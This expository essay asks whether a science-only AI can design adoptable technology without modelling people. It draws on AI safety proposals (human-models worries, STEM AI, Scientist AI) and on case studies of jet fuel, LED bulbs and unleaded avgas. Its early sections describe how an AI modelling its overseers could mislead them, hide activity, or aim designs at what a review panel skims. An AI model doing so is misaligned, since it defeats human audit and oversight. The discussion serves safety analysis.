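# Whether designing adoptable technology requires a science AI to model its human users

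## What is a science-only AI, and what counts as modelling people?

A science-only AI is a proposed AI that would be highly capable in science and engineering but know as little about people as its builders could manage. The proposal comes from AI safety research, which studies how to keep powerful AI systems from causing serious harm. Its supporters reason that a system that knew a great deal about materials, circuits and molecules but very little about human beings would be poorly equipped to deceive or manipulate anyone. Other people, or a weaker assistant program, would talk with users and pass their needs on to the AI.

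Inventions change little until people use them, and whether people take up a new pump or battery depends on their habits, equipment and budgets, and on the rules they must follow. An adoptable design is one that its intended users and buyers would take up and regulators would approve. An AI that aims for adoptable designs may need some of the knowledge about people that its builders meant to leave out.

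In their post *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) imagine that developers have built an artificial general intelligence, a system with broad competence across intellectual tasks, and want it to design the mass transit system of a new city. The developers are fairly confident, but not certain, that the AI is safe. They run it in an isolated environment on invented data about a city, then on stranger invented data to see whether it still performs well. Its designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. The developers must then decide whether to run the AI on the real city and build what it proposes. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that much depends on whether the AI has learned to model people. If it has not, they say, a design that looks good to human reviewers is more likely to be good.

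They also saw that their own example was awkward, because people will ride the transit system and it is hard even to state the task without referring to them. Moving sandbags between stations at the lowest cost would be a problem in engineering and arithmetic, but moving a city's inhabitants also requires some idea of when they travel, how far they will walk to a stop, how long someone with a pram takes to board, and how many would rather drive.

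### From distilled specialists to STEM AI

The idea is older than the 2019 post. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2015) assumed that AI systems can already build systems more intelligent than themselves, that nobody can read what the new systems contain, and that commercial pressure ensures somebody will use them anyway. Drexler proposed separating the ability to learn from the knowledge that learning produces.

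Developers have a capable AI rewrite an AI system as compactly as possible, as measured by minimum description length (MDL), on condition that the result can still learn a wide range of subjects from suitable teaching. The rewritten system loses whatever takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach again later. Vocabulary is the clearest example, because no learner can work out the words of Chinese from general principles, so a learner without them lacks them until somebody supplies them. The same is true of history and most of biology. Teachers then train separate copies of the nearly empty learner on narrow courses whose content they have audited, a practice Drexler called knowledge metering. Finally, operators can restart each trained copy from a saved state for every new task, so that it keeps nothing from the last one.

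One of his examples was a specialist that solves the structural, mechanical, thermal and aerodynamic problems of a hypersonic aircraft together, without knowing any language, politics or geophysics. This is a favourable case for the scheme because an engineer can state nearly all of the problem in physical terms, which is not true of designing a city's transit system.

Drexler was concerned with agency in general, meaning AI systems that have broad knowledge of the world, form long-range plans and carry them out. The systems he proposed would know little about people only because they would know little about nearly everything. He acknowledged that some tasks carry information about seemingly unrelated parts of the world, and that when a system has seen samples of informal, everyday knowledge, the extent of what it could infer from them "may be extraordinarily hard to judge". He also acknowledged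 that safe components could combine into a risky whole. His sketch of an engineering system placed a separate interface between the users and the specialists that do the designing.

Kumar and Garrabrant narrowed the concern from knowledge of the world to knowledge of people. They observed that practical safety research at the time mostly relied on modelling people. Debate (two AI systems argue before a human judge), recursive reward modelling and value learning, in their usual forms, all build a model of human judgement into the basic set-up. They called for more work on methods that don't model people, and named a few early examples, including measures of an AI's side effects and methods of containment.

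The following year, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) described a version called STEM AI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems from these fields and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it considers nothing outside those fields. Hubinger warned that all eleven descriptions were his own versions, which the ideas' originators might not endorse.

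Hubinger's assessment was mixed. A model confined to technical problems might still create further models that are not, so the confinement alone does not guarantee safety. Such an AI also could not help with research on aligning other AI systems to human purposes, because its own safety depends on never modelling humans. Hubinger therefore feared that STEM AI would speed up technology, including the technology for building more dangerous AI, without improving the understanding of safety.

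Hubinger's assessment bears on adoption mainly through what he called performance competitiveness: whether the finished system would fill the uses that people want advanced AI for. He thought this was perhaps one of the biggest sticking points for STEM AI, but also that solving purely technical problems, such as protein folding and nanotechnology, might bring enormous economic gains. However, a solved protein structure brings economic gains only after a company has developed a drug from it, a regulator has approved the drug and doctors have prescribed it. The argument for the usefulness of STEM AI assumes that somebody takes care of those later steps, and it leaves open how much their requirements affect the design.

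### The reasons for leaving people out

Kumar and Garrabrant gave several reasons for caution about human models, starting with the loss of independent audits. An independent audit is a check of a design by someone whose judgement the designer could not predict and aim at. If an AI has learned what people approve of, their approval is weaker evidence that its design is good.

Another reason to avoid modelling people is that developers may have a sound theory of safe AI and still implement it badly, and a malfunction that draws on information about human preferences could do more harm than one that does not. A toy example is a system whose objective has the wrong sign. A system meant to solve puzzles would then avoid solving them, whereas one meant to promote human welfare could have terrible effects. If a system accurately encodes human values, outsiders might also extort concessions from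 it by threatening what people value.

The post groups manipulation with these errors. A good psychological model of the people in charge makes it easier to break into secure systems, hide activity and mislead overseers. Kumar and Garrabrant write, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." A small mistake in building a system that models people could therefore produce one that manipulates them.

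The remaining two reasons depend on how closely a model resembles a person. "Mind crime" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for mistreating sentient beings that exist inside a computation, and a sufficiently detailed model of a human might share whatever makes humans matter morally. "Unexpected agents" refers to the risk that a system that predicts goal-directed creatures may come to contain parts with goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that human modelling increases this second risk only slightly.

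None of these reasons rests on experiment, and the post does not present them as decisive. It also explains why avoiding human models is hard. First, it is not obvious how people could use an AI that had mastered theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing to bring about a better future. Second, human models can be implicit, since even an abstract puzzle holds some information about whoever set it. Third, a product needs a specification, meaning a testable statement of what it must do, and explicit objectives tend to omit things that people care about. Kumar and Garrabrant could not see how to automate the step from a vague wish to a correct objective without modelling the people who have the wish. They added that imitating some parts of human thinking may be the best way to perform well at certain tasks.

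In its strict form, their position requires that humans alone, or systems that do not model humans, turn useful tasks into well-specified, human-independent ones. Drexler's interface would not meet this condition, because it holds the user's language and preference settings. Pairing a science-only AI with a human-facing assistant is therefore a looser proposal than the one in the 2019 post, because it allows a human model in the system and is meant to keep that model away from the most capable part. Garrabrant and another safety researcher, Rohin Shah, discussed human modelling again in 2021.

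### Four levels of human model

Kumar and Garrabrant use "human model" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. Their post starts broadly, including attempts to imitate any aspect of human thought or behaviour. It then distinguishes what people actually want on reflection from the procedures they use to evaluate it, such as approval or a quick look with limited information, and associates human models with those procedures. The example is a highly accurate model of whether people would say yes or no to descriptions of outcomes. In ordinary speech, a crash-test dummy, a table of arm lengths and a simulation of a queue are also models of humans. None of these contains anything about approval, so an argument against models of approval does not automatically apply to them.

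A wider definition is more useful for design questions. Under it, a human model is any part of a system that carries information about how people perceive, act, choose or judge. This information falls into four levels, and the transit system can illustrate each one.

**Body and senses.** This level covers people's size and strength, what they can see and hear, and what injures them. A transit designer uses it to decide how high a step should be and how hard a train may brake before standing passengers fall.

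**Task performance.** This is information about how people carry out a task with a piece of equipment, including how fast they are and what mistakes they make. Examples are how long a passenger takes to board and pay, and how often a driver misreads a signal late in a shift.

**Choice and acceptance.** A model at this level predicts what people will pick, pay for or put up with. For example, it would estimate how many commuters will take a tram instead of driving if the journey involves one change.

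**The beliefs and errors of a particular judge.** At this level, an AI models what a specific reviewer, inspector or evaluator knows, expects and overlooks. It would have such a model if it had learned that the city's review panel reads ridership forecasts closely and skims the maintenance budget.

Knowledge of human bodies helps make a tram better for its riders, while knowledge of what the review panel skims does nothing for them and is mainly useful for changing the verdict. The 2019 reasons against modelling humans therefore apply more to some models than to others. The worries about audits and manipulation apply fully to models of a particular judge and barely to a table of step heights. They apply to some extent to models of choice, since a system that can predict what commuters accept can also look for ways to make them accept something worse. The worries about mind crime and unexpected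 agents depend on how detailed the simulation is. A detailed simulation of a tired driver might conceivably raise them, but a list of reaction times would not.

What a system learns at one level can also apply at another. Inspectors rely on their eyes and get tired, as drivers do, so a system that has learned which warning lights drivers fail to notice has learned something about what an inspector might fail to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant treated human modelling as a single choice that developers should make early, either to do it very well or not to do it at all. The four levels suggest more than one choice, but a developer who allows modelling at one level can't be sure that the system won't model people at the others.

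It also matters where the knowledge about users is held. Some is explicit, in a table, rule or trained component that a developer can identify and delete. Some is implicit in the data. Counts from ticket gates, with peaks at eight in the morning and half past five, reflect the working day even if nobody has labelled it, and drawings of existing buses reflect the dimensions of the human body. Somebody else may also hold the knowledge. A planner who knows that wheelchairs catch in the gap between train and platform can give the designer a maximum gap in millimetres without explaining why. The designer then meets the limit with no model of wheelchair users, or with only the little that the limit implies about them.

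Drexler's kind of knowledge metering works best on explicit knowledge, because auditors can read a curriculum and remove things from it. Implicit knowledge is harder to control, as both Drexler and the 2019 post conceded. Leakage is information about people that reaches a science-only AI through its tasks, its data or the feedback on its work, and the amount will vary with the product.

### Scientist AI and the systems of 2026

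The similarly named "Scientist AI" takes a different approach to safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described it as a system that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build it. The LawZero researchers Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain the design by dividing agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. Scientist AI limits affordances and goal-directedness but pursues intelligence, whereas a science-only AI limits one part of intelligence, knowledge, and only in one subject. The 2025 paper mentions narrowing an AI's knowledge to a single domain as a way to reduce risk, but its design does not depend on this.

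A Scientist AI may know a great deal about people. Bengio and colleagues argued that a system can model agents, including humans, without being an agent itself, and they wanted one that explains human behaviour rather than imitating it as present systems do. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work. Before training, a processing step marks each statement in the data as either a direct observation, measurement or proof, or a claim made by some source. If a tram operator's brochure says that passengers love the new trams, the data would record that the operator claimed this. The predictor then has to estimate separately whether passengers do love them, as one of the hidden facts that might explain the claim. Training never rewards the predictor for the real-world effects of its answers. In use, a guardrail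 withholds an answer if the predicted risk of harm is too high.

The safety argument in the 2026 paper takes the form of a bound:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the share of dangerous predictors among those that do equally well on the training objective, measured at the level of performance where that share is largest. C is the factor by which the training process might increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny, because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C stays small, because nothing in the training signal favours such coordination. Neither quantity measures what the predictor knows about people. The predictor could hold information at all four levels, down to the blind spots of a particular inspector, without affecting whether the argument holds.

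If it works, Scientist AI would make the adoption problem much easier, since a designer could ask it how likely commuters are to use the tram. But the audit problem might still return if a separate search program generated thousands of designs and kept those that the predictor predicted reviewers would approve. Every prediction would be honest, yet the surviving designs would still have been selected for how likely reviewers were to approve them. The 2026 paper does not cover the safety of goal-directed systems built on top of the predictor.

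Scientist AI also remains unfinished. The paper gives requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but no completed algorithm. LawZero's public summary, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and excludes deliberate misuse and one-off honest mistakes. LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing from Nvidia in July, and the Canadian and German governments are providing 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The organisation plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, initially for monitoring other AI systems, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

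The term "AI Scientist" can also cause confusion. ARIA, a British research funding agency, uses it in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) for reasoning systems coupled with automated laboratories that form hypotheses, run experiments and start again from the results. The term describes the work a system does, not whether it lacks goals, as in Bengio's proposal, or lacks knowledge of people, as in Drexler's.

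The frontier general-purpose AI systems of 2026 are close to the opposite of a science-only AI. According to LawZero, the most powerful ones first learn by imitating vast amounts of human-written text, and are then rewarded for answers that users approve of. Human writing contains information at all four levels. The second stage goes further because it shapes the system towards the approval of its raters, which is the kind of human model that worried Kumar and Garrabrant most.

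By contrast, some narrow scientific models, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, learn from amino-acid sequences and from molecular structures that laboratories have measured. These data hold a faint trace of human concerns, because researchers chose which proteins to measure, often for medical reasons, but that trace is far from a model of anyone's judgement. Such models show that an AI can reach a very high standard in one scientific subject without learning from what people write. Designing a tram, or even a pump that a factory would buy, takes many subjects at once, and a protein-structure predictor provides no evidence on whether an AI could do that without learning from human writing.

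### What adoption asks of a design

The sociologist Everett Rogers gave the best-known account of why some inventions spread quickly, identifying five attributes of an innovation. TheoryHub's *Diffusion of Innovations*, a guide from Newcastle University, stresses that the speed of adoption depends on how individuals perceive these attributes. But an engineer can establish part of each attribute by examining the product, as the transit system again shows.

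| Attribute | Meaning | What concerns the product | What concerns people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Whether the innovation seems better than what it replaces | Journey times, energy use and running costs, compared with the old buses | Which of these gains passengers and the city care about |
| Compatibility | Whether it fits adopters' values, experience and needs, and their other technologies | Track gauge, voltage, platform height, ticket readers | Travel habits, beliefs about public transport |
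| Complexity | How hard it seems to understand and use | Number of steps needed to buy a ticket and change lines | What passengers already know and what confuses them |
| Trialability | Whether adopters can try it on a limited scale first | Whether one line can open and run by itself | Whether the city is willing to run a trial |
| Observability | Whether others can see the results | Whether the benefits show up in a visible or measurable form | Who notices, and whose example they follow |

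Trialability and observability depend mostly on the product. An engineer can divide a network into lines that work independently, or fit a display that shows the minutes saved, while knowing little about the people who will use or see them. Complexity depends on both the product and its users, so assessing it requires knowledge of users' task performance. A large part of relative advantage may be measurable, but Rogers counted social status as an advantage as well as money, and measuring a tram does not reveal how much prestige a city attaches to owning one.

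Compatibility is the most mixed of the five, because it covers both people and their equipment. The Open University's teaching material includes adopters' past experiences, their values and their other technologies. It gives the example of contraception, whose spread depends heavily on a community's religious beliefs. Religious beliefs and electrical sockets both determine whether a new product fits, but an engineer can measure a socket without studying the people who use it.

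Since all five attributes are perceptions, a designer who wants a product to spread can either improve the facts or work on the perceptions directly. Improving the facts means making the tram faster, cheaper and easier to board, and relying on people to notice. This takes mostly physical knowledge, with some information about bodies and task performance. Working on the perceptions requires a model of how people choose, and sometimes a model of a particular judge. If people perceive a product accurately, improving the facts also improves the perceptions. But if they overlook a real advantage or believe in a false one, a designer ignorant of people would lose sales to one who understood them.

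Rogers's scheme is limited here because it describes individual adopters in a social system, while a transit system has several kinds of adopter at once. The city buys it, a safety authority licenses it, drivers operate it and passengers decide every day whether to use it. Each may rank the same design differently, and the authority can veto a design that all the others like. Compatibility with other technologies is the part of the problem most accessible to a science-only AI. For example, a tram meets many of the city's demands if it fits the existing rails, overhead wire voltage and platform height. An engineer could specify all these properties without interviewing passengers.

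## Can a drop-in replacement be designed from a physical specification alone?

A drop-in replacement takes the place of an old product without changes to the equipment or habits around it. A tram that runs on a city's existing rails and wires comes close. Engineers call the boundary between one part of a system and the rest an interface, and the tram's includes track gauge, voltage and platform height. If a new product matches the old one everywhere along the interface, nothing else in the system has to change, and the designer does not need to know what the rest of the system contains. This is the strongest argument that an AI could design an adoptable product while knowing almost nothing about its users.

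### Interfaces that hide what lies behind them

The idea comes from software. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas compared two ways of dividing up a small program that builds an alphabetical index from lines of text. In the conventional version, each step of the work is a separate module, and all the modules read the same table, which packs four characters into each machine word. If a programmer changes the packing, every module has to change. In the alternative version, one module stores the text, and the others can read it only by calling that module's functions, for example to get the third character in the second word of line ten. A programmer can then change the packing by rewriting only that module, because no other module contains information about it. Parnas called this principle information hiding.

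He wanted to make software easier to change and was not writing about safety, but the principle also lets a module's programmer remain ignorant of the rest of the system. For example, a module that answers questions about stored text works equally well regardless of where the questions come from.

A little notation shows how far this reasoning can go. Let s(x) be a list of everything about product x that reaches the other side of the interface, and let f be the rule by which buyers, users and regulators accept or reject products. If f depends only on what is in the list, and the new product matches the old one on the whole list, then

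f(s(new)) = f(s(old))

for every possible f. The designer can be sure that people will treat the new product as they treated the old one, without having any idea how they choose. A small extension covers improvements. If the new product matches the old one in every respect but uses less energy, the designer also needs to know that people prefer lower bills, but not how strongly.

The reasoning can fail if the physical specification leaves out something that matters, or if people's decisions depend on things that no physical specification contains, such as a warranty or the maker's reputation.

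### Jet fuel

Synthetic jet fuel is good evidence that the approach works on an industrial scale. In the mid-2000s the aviation industry recognised that it could not adopt an alternative fuel that required modifying existing aircraft and fuel depots, so it looked for synthetic fuels with nearly the same composition and physical properties as petroleum kerosene.

Documents from ASTM International, which publishes technical standards agreed on by industry committees, define the interface. D1655 specifies petroleum jet fuel, D7566 covers fuels that contain synthetic components, and D4054 is the procedure for evaluating a new fuel. A producer following D4054 first measures the properties in the ordinary specification, then a longer list of "fit-for-purpose" properties, such as the fuel's effect on materials. If the results leave doubts, tests on components and whole engines follow.

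The limits for the finished fuel are almost entirely physical. A kilogram must release at least 42.8 megajoules when it burns. Density must be between 775 and 840 kilograms per cubic metre at 15°C, and the common American grade must not freeze above −40°C. Other limits cover viscosity, acidity, lubricity and stability when hot. The flash point, the lowest temperature at which the vapour will ignite, must be at least 38°C. That limit protects the people who handle fuel, but a designer can meet it without knowing this, since a laboratory checks it with a heated cup and a flame.

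Each type of synthetic component has its own annex in D7566. CAAFI, an American coalition that promotes alternative jet fuels, counts eight annexes, each defining the raw material, production process, required properties and blending limit. Most allow blends of up to 50 per cent synthetic component, and a few allow only 10 per cent. According to GreenAir News, the limit depends on how closely the component resembles conventional fuel in composition.

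Blending is needed mainly to supply aromatics, a group of ring-shaped molecules that many synthetic fuels almost entirely lack. As GreenAir News explains, aromatics soak into the rubber seals of a fuel system and make them swell, and without them the seals shrink. D1655 caps aromatics at 25 per cent but sets no minimum, because petroleum kerosene always contained some. A designer working from D1655 alone could therefore have produced a fuel that met every limit and still caused leaks. D7566 adds a minimum of about 8 per cent for the finished blend.

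Programmers call this problem Hyrum's law, after the software engineer Hyrum Wright. Once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its behaviours, including those its makers never promised. The seals' dependence on aromatics was unwritten but purely physical, so an AI that understood rubber chemistry could have predicted it if it had been told what the seals were made of.

A replacement jet fuel can also be classified as the fuel it replaces. Under ASTM International's *ASTM D7566-24* (2024), a blend that meets all the requirements for finished fuel counts as D1655 fuel from then on. Pilots and mechanics receive it under the old name and have no new label to read or procedure to learn.

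Fuel approval does involve human judgement. ICAO (2025), the United Nations aviation agency, describes D4054 as a basis for broad industry review and notes that aircraft and engine manufacturers, working with regulators, give a fuel its final approval. A designer has to persuade these people to accept a new kind of fuel, unless it falls under an existing annex, which reflects judgements they have already made.

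### The 60-watt bulb

Engines burn jet fuel, so it is not surprising that its specification contains little about people. A lamp is a harder test because its purpose is to help people see. In 2007 the US Congress created a prize for an LED lamp that could replace the ordinary 60-watt bulb, and the Department of Energy ran the competition as the L Prize. These were the main technical targets:

| Property | Target | Does measuring it need a model of human vision? |
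|---|---|---|
| Light output | More than 900 lumens | Yes |
| Power | At most 10 watts | No |
| Efficiency | More than 90 lumens per watt | Yes, because of the lumen |
| Colour temperature | About 2,700 to 3,000 kelvin | Yes |
| Colour rendering index | Above 90 | Yes |
| Lifetime | At least 70% of the light output after 25,000 hours | Yes, because of the lumen |
| Shape and base | Fits the outline of a standard bulb and a standard screw socket | No |

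The list looks as physical as the one for jet fuel, but the lumen is not a purely physical unit. To calculate a lamp's light output, an engineer takes the power P that it emits at each wavelength λ, weights it by the eye's sensitivity V at that wavelength, and adds up the results:

light output in lumens = 683 × Σ V(λ) × P(λ)

V is 1 for green light at 555 nanometres, where the eye is most sensitive in daylight, and practically zero in the infrared. An incandescent bulb emits most of its power as infrared, so it produces few lumens per watt.

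Colour measurements rely on a fuller model called the standard observer, a set of three curves, including V, that the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) fixed in 1931. The curves came from experiments by David Wright and John Guild, in which a total of 17 people adjusted mixtures of red, green and blue light until each mixture matched a test colour. Multiplying a lamp's spectrum by each curve and adding up the results gives three totals, and two lights with the same three totals look the same to the standard observer. Colour temperature is the temperature of an ideal glowing body whose colour comes closest to the lamp's. For the colour rendering index, engineers calculate how far the colours of eight samples shift when the lamp replaces a reference light, multiply the average shift by 4.6 and subtract the result from 100. A score above 90 therefore means an average shift of less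 than about 2.2 units.

The L Prize specification therefore contained a model of the user's body and senses, compressed into a few columns of numbers. This model made an efficient replacement possible because it let the designer use a very different spectrum that has nearly the same effect on the eye. Without it, the safe way to imitate a bulb would be to copy its whole spectrum, including the infrared, which would waste the energy the LED was meant to save.

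The standard observer is an average, so two lamps that match by its curves may look slightly different to some people, for instance because the lens of the eye yellows with age. But a designer can use the curves without learning what people believe or want. The colour rendering threshold of 90 did involve a judgement about what households would accept, which the people who set the prize's rules supplied as a number.

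Philips won in 2011 with a lamp that gave about 910 lumens for just under 10 watts. It went on sale the following year at around $50, many times the price of the bulb it replaced. The lamp fitted the socket and its light met the requirements based on the standard observer, but the technical targets did not address whether a household would choose to pay $50 for it.

### Leaded aviation petrol

The attempt to replace leaded aviation petrol has gone much less smoothly. Most small piston-engine aircraft burn 100LL, a fuel with a lead additive that raises its octane rating and so prevents knocking, a form of uncontrolled combustion that can wreck an engine. About 175,000 such aircraft are flying in the United States, and they burned an estimated 180 million gallons in 2023, according to the *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) from the American aviation regulator, the Federal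 Aviation Administration (FAA). Congress has directed the FAA to help end the use of leaded fuel by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska.

The FAA has concluded that a true drop-in replacement for 100LL is not feasible. One obstacle is that the specification requires the fuel to contain lead, so no unleaded fuel can meet it. Parnas made a similar mistake on a small scale, which he called a design error. He specified that one of his modules would deliver its results in a particular order. The other modules did not need that order, and requiring it ruled out some good designs.

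Lead is also hard to replace. The FAA has approved some lower-octane unleaded petrols for most low-performance engines, but high-performance engines need more octane. An industry research group evaluated 279 experimental fuels, and a later FAA programme tried various chemistries without finding an unleaded fuel that both met the old specification and suited every engine.

General Aviation Modifications, Inc. (GAMI) developed an unleaded fuel called G100UL and obtained a supplemental type certificate for it, which is FAA permission to modify an approved aircraft design. The certificate now covers all spark-ignition aeroplanes and their engines, but not helicopters. An applicant for this kind of certificate has to show that aircraft using the fuel comply with FAA regulations, but not that the fuel performs as 100LL does. The FAA does not examine whether the fuel suits the tanks, hoses and pumps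 that handle it before it reaches the aircraft. The applicant keeps the test data.

Some pilots who used G100UL reported leaks, stains and bubbled paint, according to the Alameda County Superior Court's *Order Denying Motion of CEH to Enforce and Modify Consent Judgment*. The aircraft manufacturer Cirrus ran its own tests, reported concerns that the fuel degraded the sealant in fuel tanks, and did not approve it for its aircraft. GAMI denied that its fuel had caused the pilots' problems, and the court did not decide who was right.

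GAMI wrote its own specification for G100UL, which the FAA approved, instead of taking the fuel through ASTM's consensus process. It also declined to share technical information without a confidentiality agreement. Piper Aircraft told the court it could not judge whether the fuel was safe in its aeroplanes without an ASTM standard and supporting data. The FAA accepts independent specifications for fuels approved this way, but says a consensus standard helps a fuel gain market acceptance because manufacturers and airports rely on it for risk assessment and warranties.

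In 2011 the Center for Environmental Health, a campaign group, sued fuel sellers in California over lead pollution. In a 2014 settlement, the sellers agreed to supply the lowest-lead aviation petrol that was approved and "commercially available". In January 2025 the group asked the court to make them sell G100UL. Its *Reply Brief on behalf of CEH* (2025) called the opposition an unprecedented industry attack on an approved fuel. The court refused on 30 May 2025. It held that "commercially available" implied likely demand, and that demand required a general consensus in the industry that the fuel was safe, compatible and effective. The judge also noted that many of the airports had only one tank for aviation petrol, that a second would cost between $300,000 and $900,000, and that police and rescue helicopters could not use G100UL. The group may ask again as the evidence develops.

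By summer 2026 producers had made more than a million gallons of G100UL, but only four airports were selling it. Two rival fuels, 100R (Swift Fuels) and UL100 (LyondellBasell and VP Racing), are going through a different FAA process that tests compatibility with the supply chain and requires a consensus standard. The FAA expects that process to finish in 2027. Whichever fuel an owner chooses, the aircraft will need at least a new label by the fuel tank, new pages in its handbook and a logbook entry.

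The competing unleaded fuels may also be incompatible with each other. AVweb's *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* reported in July 2026 that each developer supports mixing its fuel with 100LL in an aircraft's tank, but none supports mixing it with a competitor's unleaded fuel. If tests confirm that the fuels do not mix, different regions could end up selling different fuels, and a pilot might land far from home and find no fuel the aircraft can use. Ryan (2026), in *Final Unleaded Plan Answers Some Questions, But Puts Off Others*, credits the FAA with treating this risk openly, but notes that the agency still has no measure of how widely available a new fuel must be before 100LL can disappear. A fuller plan should follow in late 2027.

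### Which failures were physical?

Some of these problems resemble the shrinking seals in jet fuel systems. Whether G100UL attacks a given sealant and whether two fuels stay stable when mixed are questions of chemistry, so a science-only AI could work on them. Its difficulty would be finding out which materials the fuel will touch. Small aircraft can be decades old, and their owners may have resealed and repainted them with products that appear on no factory drawing. Identifying those products would require a survey of hangars, but not a theory of how pilots think.

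The mixing problem is also physical, but it arose because three developers chose different chemistries, so no one could have written the full requirement into a specification before the rival fuels existed.

Other failures were institutional. Piper complained that it lacked information, which a better fuel alone would not have supplied. GAMI could have answered that complaint by publishing its data, but that decision belongs to a company's managers rather than a designer of molecules. Manufacturers' warranties, fear of liability and the law limiting when airports may stop selling 100LL are also outside the fuel's chemistry.

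The physical and institutional failures are hard to separate completely. If the manufacturers had received the data and found the sealant safe, they might have approved the fuel. If they had found it unsafe, their refusal would have had a physical cause. The court left the question of damage open, so its ruling doesn't show whether institutions rejected a good fuel or a bad one.

G100UL is therefore weak evidence against the interface argument, which applies only to products that match the old one. The approval did not require G100UL to match 100LL, and helicopters could not legally use it. A fuel that served every aircraft would not have needed a second tank. The case does count against assuming that official permission is enough for adoption. Aircraft owners also considered warranties and manufacturers' advice, so even a perfect chemical match might have met resistance if it had a new name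 and its test data were withheld. Synthetic jet fuel avoided this problem because ASTM's members had reviewed the data and the finished fuel kept the old name.

### Designing within an interface and choosing one

So far the interface has mostly been fixed, but sometimes a better product would break it, and somebody has to decide whether the improvement is worth the disruption. The FAA's plan mentions three options for aircraft owners. They could keep their engines as they are and wait for a high-octane unleaded fuel. They could burn an available lower-octane fuel and modify the engines that knock on it, for instance by changing the ignition timing or adding a system that injects a knock-suppressing fluid. They could also replace the engine with one that burns jet fuel, which is widely available. Each option keeps a different part of the current system.

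A science-only AI could calculate much of what each option involves, including the loss of power, the hours of labour and the cost of parts. But it could not work out from physics how many owners would rather sell an aircraft than pay for a new engine. The new product no longer matches the old one, so in the earlier notation f(s(new)) may differ from f(s(old)), and finding out whether it does requires knowing something about f. The choice also raises a question of fairness, because one option puts most of the cost on owners of high-performance aircraft and another puts more of it on fuel producers and airports. A designer working within an interface does not face these questions, because whoever fixed the interface has already answered them.

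A person can answer these questions before the design work starts and give the AI the answers as constraints. The L Prize did this with its targets for shape and base. A light fitting built around LEDs could have spread their heat over a larger surface, but householders would have had to replace their existing fittings. Congress chose to keep the socket. The engineers who entered the competition then worked on heat and light within a fixed outline, and never had to estimate how many people would hire an electrician to replace a fitting. For aviation petrol, the equivalent constraint might be that the fuel must work in every existing engine without modification and mix safely with 100LL and with each rival fuel.

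Fixing the interface in advance may exclude a much better product, and the person who writes the constraint may not know what is possible. The aviation industry spent years looking for an unleaded fuel that would meet the entire old specification before the FAA concluded that there was none. An AI can help without modelling anyone, by reporting that no design meets the constraint or by giving the best design for each of several interfaces, along with its physical drawbacks. A person who knows the adopters then chooses among them. Whoever writes the constraint should also avoid Parnas's mistake and include only what the other side of the interface needs. For example, a specification for aircraft fuel should require that the fuel resist knocking, not that it contain lead.

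## What must a designer know about people to fit existing work?

Existing work is harder to measure than a physical part such as a socket, because much of it consists of undocumented habits, shortcuts and conversations. A product that fits the work has to suit these, which is part of what Rogers meant by compatibility. An AI designing such a product would need some account of how people do the work, and how much detail it needs depends heavily on the job.

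### The user inside the product

Some sociologists argue that every usable object reflects assumptions about the person who will use it. If designers could form those assumptions only by studying people, a science-only AI could not design anything that people handle.

The French sociologist Madeleine Akrich made this argument in "The De-Scription of Technical Objects" (1992). Nova (2009), in *Akrich about scripts*, describes it as a study of electrification in developing countries and of how users' attributes end up in equipment. Akrich called the result a script because, like a film script, it assigns roles to the people involved. In one of her cases, the makers of a solar lighting kit connected the panel, battery and lamp with wires of fixed length and non-standard plugs. The kit was therefore built for a user who would leave the wiring alone, and a household could not easily lengthen the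 wires to suit its rooms.

In 1991, the British sociologist Steve Woolgar published a study of how a microcomputer company tested a new model on trial users. He argued that the company was "configuring the user", meaning that it was deciding who the users would be and limiting what they could do. According to *ip 1 uses users and usability*, an online commentary on the study, testers and subjects discussed whether the subjects were behaving as real users would. The company evidently already had an idea of a real user and compared the subjects with it.

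Both studies are good evidence that products carry assumptions about users, but neither shows that a designer must know what those assumptions are. An engineer who copies the height of an old door handle also copies an assumption about how far people can reach, perhaps without thinking about reach. The assumptions can also be wrong, since real households may have altered the wiring. An observer can therefore find assumptions about users in a product even if its designer misunderstood those users or never thought about them.

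Later researchers also questioned how much these early studies could establish. *Reconfiguring the user*, an ethnographic study of a software method that involves users throughout development, found that designers configure users, but that users and the designers' own organisations also configure designers. Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams treat Woolgar's paper as a striking example of why their field should pay more attention to its methods. They want researchers to link a series of studies instead of relying on snapshots.

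Human designers who don't study their users often imagine people like themselves. A science-only AI has no body or job of its own to draw on, so its assumptions about users would come from old designs, standards, the person who wrote the specification, or chance. For example, setting a keypad to switch off after five seconds assumes that users will finish by then, even if the designer chose the figure to save the battery. To check that figure, the AI would need some information about how fast people work.

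### Adding up a task in seconds

For skilled work at a keyboard, what a designer must know about people fits in a few lines. In *The Keystroke-Level Model for User Performance Time with Interactive Systems*, Card, Moran and Newell (1980) proposed a way to predict how long an expert will take to do a given task on a given computer. The analyst lists every small action the task requires, looks up a standard time for each, and adds up these times and any time spent waiting for the computer.

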